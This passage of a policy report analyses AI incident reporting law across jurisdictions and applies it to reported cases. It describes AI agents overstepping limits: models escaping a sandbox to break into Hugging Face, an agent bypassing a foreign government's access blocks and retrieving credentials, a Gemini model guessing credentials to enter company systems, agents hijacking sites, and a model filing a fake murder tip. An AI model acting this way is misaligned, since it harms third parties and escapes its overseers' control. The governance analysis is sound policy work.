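### Models that never leave the company

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the article for the view that the definition arguably doesn't cover the break-in, which is not its conclusion.

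They are right about Hugging Face only if a break-in that causes none of the four harms still counts as a serious incident, and if the Act covers the models that carried it out. The first condition depends on non-binding guidelines and a voluntary code. The case for it is fairly strong for OpenAI, which signed the Code, and weaker for a developer that did not.

The second is harder. According to TNW, the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, treats this as a gap in the law, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model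 contains a similar exclusion, which Open Future (2025), a digital policy group, stressed in its submission to the Commission.

Lawyers on the other side rely mostly on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and nobody's rights are affected. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines give internal use as an example of placing a model on the market when it is essential for serving third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum published by Apollo Research, examines several readings that would bring in-house models under the Act, along with the objections to them. One reading is based on the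 fact that developers rarely use a model on its own internally. They build it into a system with tools and permissions, and Apollo Research argues that the model should then count as placed on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover what they keep in-house.

These arguments are strongest for a company that uses an unreleased model in its work, for example to write code for a product it sells. They are weaker for a company that is testing such a model, as OpenAI was in July, because Article 2(8) explicitly excludes testing. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator could try to apply the Act to a developer that lets an agent act on the live internet, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. However, the argument would be weak, because the Act's definition of such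 testing is aimed at trials of a product's intended purpose.

A simpler and better reason to think the break-in was reportable is that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it, and OpenAI described only the other model as pre-release. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion for models that have not reached the market would not apply to it. A future break-in by unreleased models alone would lack that link, and the luck mentioned in Bastians and Herbosch's title would then matter. No released model is known to have been involved in the Medicare access, and the people whose statistics were at stake live outside the EU, so the Commission's example about people's rights doesn't support a duty to report it either. An affected country outside Europe therefore cannot count on the EU's reporting duty.

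OpenAI has sometimes reported more than the law clearly requires. According to the Commission, it also filed a report on the German wiki that its agents hijacked in May, although nothing had been stolen and nobody had shown measurable harm. TNW notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report fell under. Other companies may be less forthcoming. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. Fischer and Presta say Google told the public only after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked for comment.

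### Ten incidents against eight criteria

Lawyers have mostly worked through one event at a time. Gomez and colleagues instead built their own set of criteria and ran ten incidents through it, to find out where tests of this kind break down. Their question differs slightly from the legal one. They ask whether an incident needs an international response, which could be coordination between governments ("escalate") or only shared information and support ("alert"). Anything else they discard. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

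1. Was AI a cause of the event?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the event involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, escalate at once, whether or not harm has occurred.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
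6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Criterion 3 draws on the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Criterion 4 follows the EU's rules for financial firms, which must add together computer failures with the same root cause.

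| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users made sexualised images without consent | Escalate | Severity, once assessed together |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severity, once assessed together |
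| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Signs of a wider risk, without severe harm |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Military AI used to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
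| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversible effects |
| Russian-linked websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversible effects |

Five incidents were escalated, two produced an alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's part was easy to identify, and less well when harm built up gradually. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of the severity scale. The assessors escalated both only because they judged the incidents as a group, so those two results depend more on judgement than the table suggests.

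The finding on existing laws most relevant to the OpenAI cases is that the AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer can see the danger but not its result. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may know within hours but never learn what the thief did with them. Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues call this a detection asymmetry, in which the companies that can see the hazard have the least reason to report it, and those who could assess the harm cannot see the event that led to it.

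They also found that developers cannot apply some thresholds in practice. To test for breaches of fundamental rights, a company would first have to list every relevant obligation in EU law and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data. California's numbers are easy to check but very high, so a cyberattack that affected 10,000 people could fall well below them. The EU's financial rules take a middle course, with triggers such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or losses above 100,000 euros. The remaining two faults concern harm spread thinly over many users, which laws built around single events tend to miss.

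Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have decided some of them differently, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. There is no independent set of correct answers to compare theirs with, so they can show that their criteria give results they consider sensible, but not that those results are correct. They assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

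The criteria would have brought both of those later events to other governments' attention. The Hugging Face break-in meets criterion 3 on a plain reading, because OpenAI's models left its sandbox and OpenAI found out from the victim. The Medicare access is harder to classify. The agent got past a foreign government's access blocks, which an assessor could call a loss of control, but OpenAI had given it internet access, so it did not have to escape a sandbox first. If the assessor did not apply criterion 3, the event would probably have been an alert, because a near miss had exposed a failure that could recur in other countries.

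### How much to report

Arnold and Llerena argue that current legal tests make reporting depend on facts that an investigation often has to establish, such as whether a model deceived its developer or showed a greater risk of catastrophe, even though the report is what would start that investigation. Governments also learn little from a rule limited to mass casualties, because they would hear about an event of that size anyway. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Aviation, industrial safety and banking already collect reports of near misses, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires this.

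The main problem with a wide rule is the number of reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe automated monitors inside AI companies that already raise more alerts than staff can easily check, and a duty to pass on every alert would move that problem to a government office with fewer people. A report also has little value if it sits in a state agency with limited authority. Badly designed rules can reduce safety work too. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty to report, and nothing requires the assessment to be thorough, a company can avoid the duty by assessing less.

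Several of their remedies address the burden of reporting. Companies could send a short notice first, give details later if officials ask, and report less urgent events periodically in anonymised batches. Legislators could reserve the narrow categories for demanding disclosures and use wide ones where a report needs only a date and a summary. An agency with power to adjust the list of reportable events could drop types of event once it understood them. On liability, the Commission has already made clear that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

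The OpenAI cases suggest that the number of reports would be manageable if the trigger were specific enough. By early October, OpenAI had sent 100 or more notices covering months of activity at one of the largest developers, and a regulator could handle that many. A rule requiring a report whenever an agent gained access to someone else's system without permission would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. The developer could apply it using its own logs, without estimating harm or deciding whether a model had been deceptive.

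Such a rule would still leave permission open to dispute, as OpenAI's silence towards the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare shows. Counting failed attempts to get past access controls could steeply increase the number of reports, since agents run into login pages and blocked addresses all the time. But if failed attempts don't count, a developer would not have to report an agent that tried and failed to get past every access control in a government system.

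## Who must file a report, with which authority, and by when

At the end of 2026, few laws specify which authority a developer must report an event to and by when. The EU requires reports from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, California from frontier developers, and China from companies that offer generative AI to its public. Reporting laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The EU has postponed its other reporting duty, which covers high-risk systems such as the patient-ranking tool in Lisbon, until at least December 2027.

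### Which foreign companies the laws cover

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The current Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI system. An American firm that ranks job applicants for a Portuguese employer is therefore covered even if its software runs entirely in Virginia.

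The output rule mentions systems but not models. The Act's rules for models apply to the developer of a general-purpose model only if it places one on the market, so the dispute over unreleased models matters a great deal. The output rule is also a poor fit for an agent that breaks into a European server, because nobody in Europe is using the agent's output.

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. This requirement has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, except for open-weight models without systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's requests. It can file an incident report for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for reporting.

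California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, wherever they are based. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The harm doesn't have to happen in California either, so an event in Canberra could trigger the duty to report if it met the definition of a critical safety incident. The computing threshold narrows the law far more than geography does. Schwab and colleagues judged that, as of 30 July 2026, no developer with headquarters in their twenty jurisdictions had crossed it. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both fell short on estimated computing power. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure, so a developer may have to report to the EU but not to California.

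New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and its reporting duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also targets large frontier developers but sets its own deadline and penalties, so a company cannot reuse its California procedure there unchanged.

Schwab and colleagues found no channel for reporting serious incidents in South Korea's AI Framework Act or its enforcement decree. The act, in force since January 2026, does apply to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and it requires large foreign companies to name a representative in the country. The only Korean reporting provision they found is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which ask financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately about an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial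 system. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a further rule for operators of the most powerful AI systems, which may close part of the gap.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI bind foreign companies that offer such services to the public in China. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The rules set no number of days. If a foreign service breaks them, the internet regulator can arrange for other agencies to block it. Because the reporting duty applies to illegal content, an agent's break-in would not normally require a report. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a major incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. Those deadlines apply to the owner of the attacked network, not to the company whose agent attacked it.

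### High-risk systems: a report to the country where the incident occurred

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on sale) of the member state where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that hasn't finished investigating may send an incomplete report first. The authority must then notify the Commission immediately.

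Sources give different start dates for this duty. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used online copy of the law, gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The bank is right in practice, although the legal reason is indirect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the sections that define a high-risk system and set out most duties of providers and deployers, but not Article 73 itself. Until those sections apply, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 has nothing to apply to.

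Many existing systems will stay outside the rules even after 2027. The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the Lisbon hospital is private and keeps using a triage tool it bought in 2026, the provider may never have to file a report under Article 73.

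Medical devices are a further exception. If the triage tool counts as one, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The patient's death would be reported to the authorities through the older reporting system for medical devices.

The Commission had not published final guidelines on Article 73 by early December 2026. It published a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, it still told providers to prepare for August 2026. Even a final version would not specify when the developer of a general-purpose model must report, because the guidelines cover only high-risk systems, as Freshfields notes.

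The Omnibus also created an exception to the rule that reports go to the country of the incident. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and providers of the high-risk ones will report to the AI Office instead. Suppose a Californian developer sells a hiring tool built on its own model, has its representative in Dublin, and the tool illegally rejects disabled applicants in Portugal. Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to pass the information to the authority where the provider or its representative is situated, which is Ireland, but does not mention the country where the applicants live. The Portuguese authority may ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. But the request has to set out the facts, which the Portuguese authority may not have if it never received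 the report.

### General-purpose models: a report to the AI Office

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act doesn't define either phrase. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking it since August 2026.

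The voluntary Code of Practice replaces the vague deadline with specific ones for companies that have signed it. A signatory sends a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

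OpenAI filed a report on the hijacked German wiki but not on RubyGems, which its agents hijacked in the same month. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may therefore have had a defensible reason for reporting only one of the incidents, but nobody outside the company can check that reason against a published standard.

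The Commission has asked for information but has not issued fines. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the affair in October as the first test of whether the rules would be enforced. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices since. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about themselves, since the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

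### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital, that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty under Article 73, including its deadlines. Article 26 is among the postponed provisions, so the AI Act does not oblige the Lisbon hospital to tell anyone until December 2027 at the earliest.

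The wording of the 15-day limit could cause trouble once it applies. The period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The quoted phrase probably covers cases where the deployer files the report itself. But it could also mean that the provider's time starts when the hospital notices the incident, even if the hospital takes two weeks to tell the provider. A cautious provider will write a short notification deadline into its customer contracts.

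Only the provider of a general-purpose model has a duty to report on it. If the Dublin software firm notices that the Californian model inside its product is failing, the AI Act does not require it to tell the AI Office. SB 53 does not require deployers to report either, but it requires California's Office of Emergency Services to take reports from the public as well as from developers, so a foreign hospital or website owner can report there. A person who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer under the AI Act and does not have to report.

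### Triggers, deadlines, recipients and penalties

| Law | Who files | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies now) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
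| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where it occurred; AI Office for some systems | 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, SB 53 (applies now) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 million dollars per violation, for large developers only |
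| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer with revenue above 500 million dollars | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for later ones |
| China, generative AI rules (apply now) | Provider of a service to the public in China | Illegal content | No fixed period | "Relevant" authorities | Warnings, suspension, and fines under other laws |
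| South Korea, financial guidelines (voluntary) | Financial company | Actual or possible AI incident that could become systemic | Immediately | Financial supervisor | None |

The European figure for high-risk systems comes from Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The article of the Act that sets this fine doesn't name Article 73, so a provider could dispute the fine before a national regulator. The Omnibus removes this doubt for systems under the AI Office by extending the fine to breaches of any applicable provision.

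A company with annual turnover of 40 billion euros faces a maximum fine of 1.2 billion euros in Europe, but at most one million dollars for a first missed report in California or New York. The fine is unlikely to make a company of that size file in California. It has more to fear from a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

### If the clock had started on 12 August

OpenAI's security team had a written record of the Medicare access by 12 August 2026, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. Subtracting each of the usual deadlines from those 29 days shows how late the email would have been.

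| Deadline | Report due | Delay by 10 September | Did the rule cover the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California, urgent cases) | 13 August | 28 days | No. Nobody faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 days | No. The law was not in force, and the event does not fit its definition |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breaches) | 17 August | 24 days | Doubtful, because OpenAI had not released the model |
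| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 days | No. The event was not a critical safety incident |
| 15 days (EU, Article 73) | 27 August | 14 days | No. The rule covers high-risk systems and does not apply yet |

OpenAI would have missed every deadline in the table, but none of them clearly applied to it. The Code came closest to applying. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the AI Act should be updated to cover models still in testing. Even if the Code applied to the model in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have owed the report to the AI Office in Brussels.

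The deadline also depends on the event it is counted from. OpenAI says it delayed because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. If a law counted only from when the company determined that an incident had occurred, OpenAI could argue that it made that determination in September. Article 73 prevents that argument by counting from when the company becomes aware of the incident and accepting an incomplete first report. Under a 72-hour rule drafted the same way, OpenAI would have had to send Australia a short notice by Saturday 15 August. Services Australia would then have had 26 more days to close the weakness and, if the notice mentioned the credentials the model had retrieved, to replace them.

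### Whether anyone has to tell the affected country

Inside the EU, Article 73 reports will normally go directly to the member state where the incident occurred. Reports on systems under the AI Office instead pass to the country of the provider or its representative. Providers of general-purpose models tell national authorities only "as appropriate", and "national competent authorities" in the Act means those of member states.

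No AI law discussed here requires a developer to notify a government outside the law's own territory, or requires the authority that receives a report to pass it on to one. The AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement, but doesn't require it. In California, SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to send reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so a ministry in Canberra could not obtain one by filing a request. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual summary, but an anonymised summary published months later won't help the owner of a compromised server.

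A country that relies on another's law is therefore in a weak position. Switzerland has no reporting duty of its own, and Schwab and colleagues consulted an expert reviewer who attributed its lack of AI legislation to reliance on the EU's AI Act. A Swiss incident might trigger a European report if the provider is on the EU market, but the report would go to Brussels or a member state, with no duty to send Bern a copy. Schwab and colleagues also cite an argument that companies can comply with AI rules market by market, giving full documentation to European customers and the minimum elsewhere while selling the same model to both. Incident reports are even easier to divide this way, since a company can report to Brussels and not to Canberra at no extra cost.

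Even the European Commission, which has the strongest reporting duty of any regulator discussed here, cannot assume that companies will tell it where harm occurred. In November it was still asking two American companies where in the EU their incidents had had effects.

### Reporting periods in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues treat a reporting duty as a chain with four parts: an authority to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a period for reporting, and a consequence for failing to report. Across the twenty jurisdictions they found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting. Only six give a period in hours or days:

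- two guidelines from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, set six hours;
- a Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts sets 72 hours;
- Article 73 of the AI Act and the Omnibus provision based on it set two to 15 days;
- the EU's Code of Practice sets the schedule for its signatories.

The other 21 provisions use terms such as "promptly" or "in a reasonable timeframe", give no deadline, or leave it to later rules. Brazil's general AI bill, for example, leaves the deadline to an authority that has not yet set one, and the bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Nineteen provisions set no consequence for failing to report. Only Article 73, the Omnibus provision and the Brazilian court resolution combine a fixed deadline with a consequence, and the Brazilian resolution applies to public bodies, not developers.

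Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany rely on EU law. Extensive regulation doesn't guarantee a reporting rule. Australia had 45 provisions in the mapping, but only two covered incident reporting, and the one aimed at providers was non-binding guidance.

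Schwab and colleagues list three binding duties on providers as in force, all from the EU, but two of them concern high-risk systems and will have no practical effect until December 2027. Article 55(1)(c) is therefore the only binding duty in the sample that a developer can breach today, and it sets no fixed reporting deadline.

Regulators and courts often decide whether someone acted without undue delay, so a duty can be breached even if it has no stated period. A developer that waited 29 days to report a confirmed break-in would have trouble defending itself. Schwab and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that such a duty "has no point at which it can be breached". But a vague period leaves the argument until after the event, when the affected country has already lost the time. With a fixed deadline, an engineer or lawyer at the company knows on the first day when the report is due.

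India, Israel and South Korea route some AI incidents through reporting systems they already run. These systems have staff and known addresses, but they usually keep their original reporting criteria, which may not cover an AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment. Israel and India have adapted some of their criteria to avoid this. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion, and India lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule covers.

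Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to compare 24 countries' preparations for frontier AI. At most seven of the countries (fewer than 30 percent) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

India is the only jurisdiction in the twenty-country mapping that deliberately leaves out penalties. Its AI guidelines separate the planned national incident database from any threat of punishment, and an advisory committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. The OpenAI cases give only slight evidence on whether that works better than fines. OpenAI notified Services Australia late, but no AI law required it to do so. By September, it had filed no formal report on RubyGems under a law that carries the heaviest fines of all.

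## Warning the affected country, and what cybersecurity practice offers

Reports under the new AI laws go to officials in Brussels or Sacramento, who don't have to warn countries outside their jurisdiction. Cybersecurity teams met a similar problem decades ago, because a flaw in one company's software puts its customers at risk everywhere. They developed conventions for passing warnings from whoever notices a danger to the people who can act on it, and governments later wrote some of these into law.

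### How a cyber warning travels

Suppose a researcher in Brazil finds a flaw in a Canadian company's database software. She reports it privately to the company, which confirms the flaw and writes a patch, an update that removes it. They agree on a date, the company releases the patch, and then she publishes the details so that the software's users can check whether they are safe. Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. If the company ignores her, she can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh, which contacts the maker and normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch is ready. Without such a deadline, a maker could leave a reported flaw unfixed for as long as nobody else knew about it.

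Each flaw also gets a number. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which started in 1999, authorises several hundred organisations to assign them. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in the logging tool Log4j that alarmed system administrators around the world in December 2021. An administrator in Lisbon who saw that number in an American bulletin could check whether her systems had the flaw, and she knew that a German advisory with the same number was about the same problem.

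Most countries have a national response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, that collects warnings, passes them to organisations at home and exchanges them with teams abroad. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has encouraged countries to set up these teams and share information across borders. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, point out that this work mainly concerns cyber threats.

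The EU has made parts of the system compulsory. Its NIS2 Directive covers operators in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and central government. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which means most connected devices and software. The Act's reporting duty started on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules take effect in December 2027.

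| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The operator whose service suffers the incident | The manufacturer of the product |
| What triggers a report | A significant incident | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security |
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
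| Final report | One month after the fuller notification | 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability; one month after the fuller notification for an incident |
| Who hears in other member states | Affected states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | ENISA, and response teams in states where the product is on sale |

Under NIS2, the operator's early warning must state, where applicable, whether the incident could affect other countries. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the national authorities must inform the others without undue delay. So an official can start warning them on the first day, before anyone knows the cause. Neither law requires anyone to warn a country outside the EU.

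### Where the chain breaks for AI

NIS2 requires the victim of an incident to report it. In ordinary hacking the duty has to fall on the victim, since the attacker won't report anything. But when an AI agent breaks in, the company running the agent may at first be the only one that knows. If the Medicare portal had belonged to a Portuguese agency, that agency would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out. It would have found out from OpenAI, 83 days after the access. NIS2 would not have required OpenAI to report, because companies report incidents that affect the services they provide, and the break-in disrupted nothing at OpenAI.

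The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, since it places the duty to report on the maker. But it covers products on the EU market, which excludes an experimental model in training. It was also written with attackers in mind, so a manufacturer must report a vulnerability when a malicious actor has exploited it. An agent that gets past access blocks while looking up a statistic is not an exploited vulnerability, and it is not clearly a malicious actor. If the agent used a flaw in another company's server software, that company would have to report it, but only if it learned of the event.

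Another difficulty is that an AI model's behaviour differs from a software vulnerability, as a case in Philadelphia shows. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send police information about unsolved killings, and submitted a made-up tip written as if by someone who might know something. The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

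The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, told the police on 7 October, and met them the next day. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, although 81 days had passed between the tip and Anthropic's notice. They had known nothing until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A 72-hour deadline counted from the discovery would have brought the notice forward by six days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days before the discovery.

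Everything on the police website worked as its designers intended, so there was nothing to patch and nothing for the CVE programme to number. Anthropic fixed the problem on its own side by shutting down the automated test and adding a validation step. In its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic sorts such events into four categories:

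- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a token or fee that protected some data;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool.

Only the software flaw fits the system for handling vulnerabilities, and even there the owner's patch fixes one flaw without changing the model's tendency to look for others. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. This differs from a patch because nobody can check for the tendency with a yes-or-no test, and other companies' models may have the same tendency.

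An identifier for the behaviour would still help. A police force in Perth with a similar tip form would learn from the Philadelphia case, but it has no number to search for and no way to tell whether two news stories describe the same event. The AI Incident Database solves part of this by numbering events, but it doesn't link a false murder tip to another agent's false complaint to a tax office if both came from the same failure in training.

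Many AI failures involve no break-in. Agarwal and Nene give the example of an automated spam filter on a telephone network that blocks legitimate messages. They argue that India's cybersecurity and data protection rules don't cover such failures. A national response team that received a warning about one might reasonably conclude that the problem was outside its remit.

A developer may not know which office to warn. The Medicare notice went to a public mailbox, and OpenAI had more than 100 organisations to notify. Many websites publish a file, security.txt, with the address of their security contact, but it is meant for people reporting flaws in the site. In the cases that involved American government agencies, Anthropic notified each agency and also briefed the White House. A foreign company that needs to warn a ministry in Canberra or Nairobi has no equally obvious central office to contact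 as well. The national response team would be a good guess, although no AI law requires the company to contact it.

### When the developer's own government hears first

Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, independently and during tests of models they had not released, that some cryptographic methods now in use online have mathematical flaws. In the joint statement that made the findings public on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Other governments learned of the danger well after the US did, but outsiders cannot work out how long they waited because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

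On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack on the cryptographic standards meant to replace today's. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of discoveries affecting systems currently in use but did not describe them. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NSA's wording left it unclear whether the two were connected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on Thursday that they were not. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred the questions to the NSA.

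A shared identifier would have prevented some of that confusion. The CVE programme lets an organisation reserve a number before it publishes any details. If the NSA had included one in its warning, readers could have seen that Monday's research was a separate matter. But a CVE number normally belongs to a particular product, and these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics.

That also explains part of the route the warning took. There was no single maker to write to, and many of the algorithms used worldwide are American standards. A small circle of recipients also makes a leak less likely. Secrecy does not seem to have been automatic. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two other attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened form of the cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use.

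Britain heard early because it is a close intelligence partner of the United States. A country equally dependent on the same algorithms, but without that relationship, may have had no warning before the NSA's announcement. Its officials then had to decide how fast to replace their encryption without knowing which algorithms were weak. Those who knew more gave conflicting signals. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, while Britain kept its target of 2030 for the most important systems and denied any immediate threat.

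An intelligence agency that learns of such a weakness early can also use it to read other countries' messages. The United States has a standing process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for such purposes. There is no public evidence that it withheld this one for that reason, but a foreign government has no way to check.

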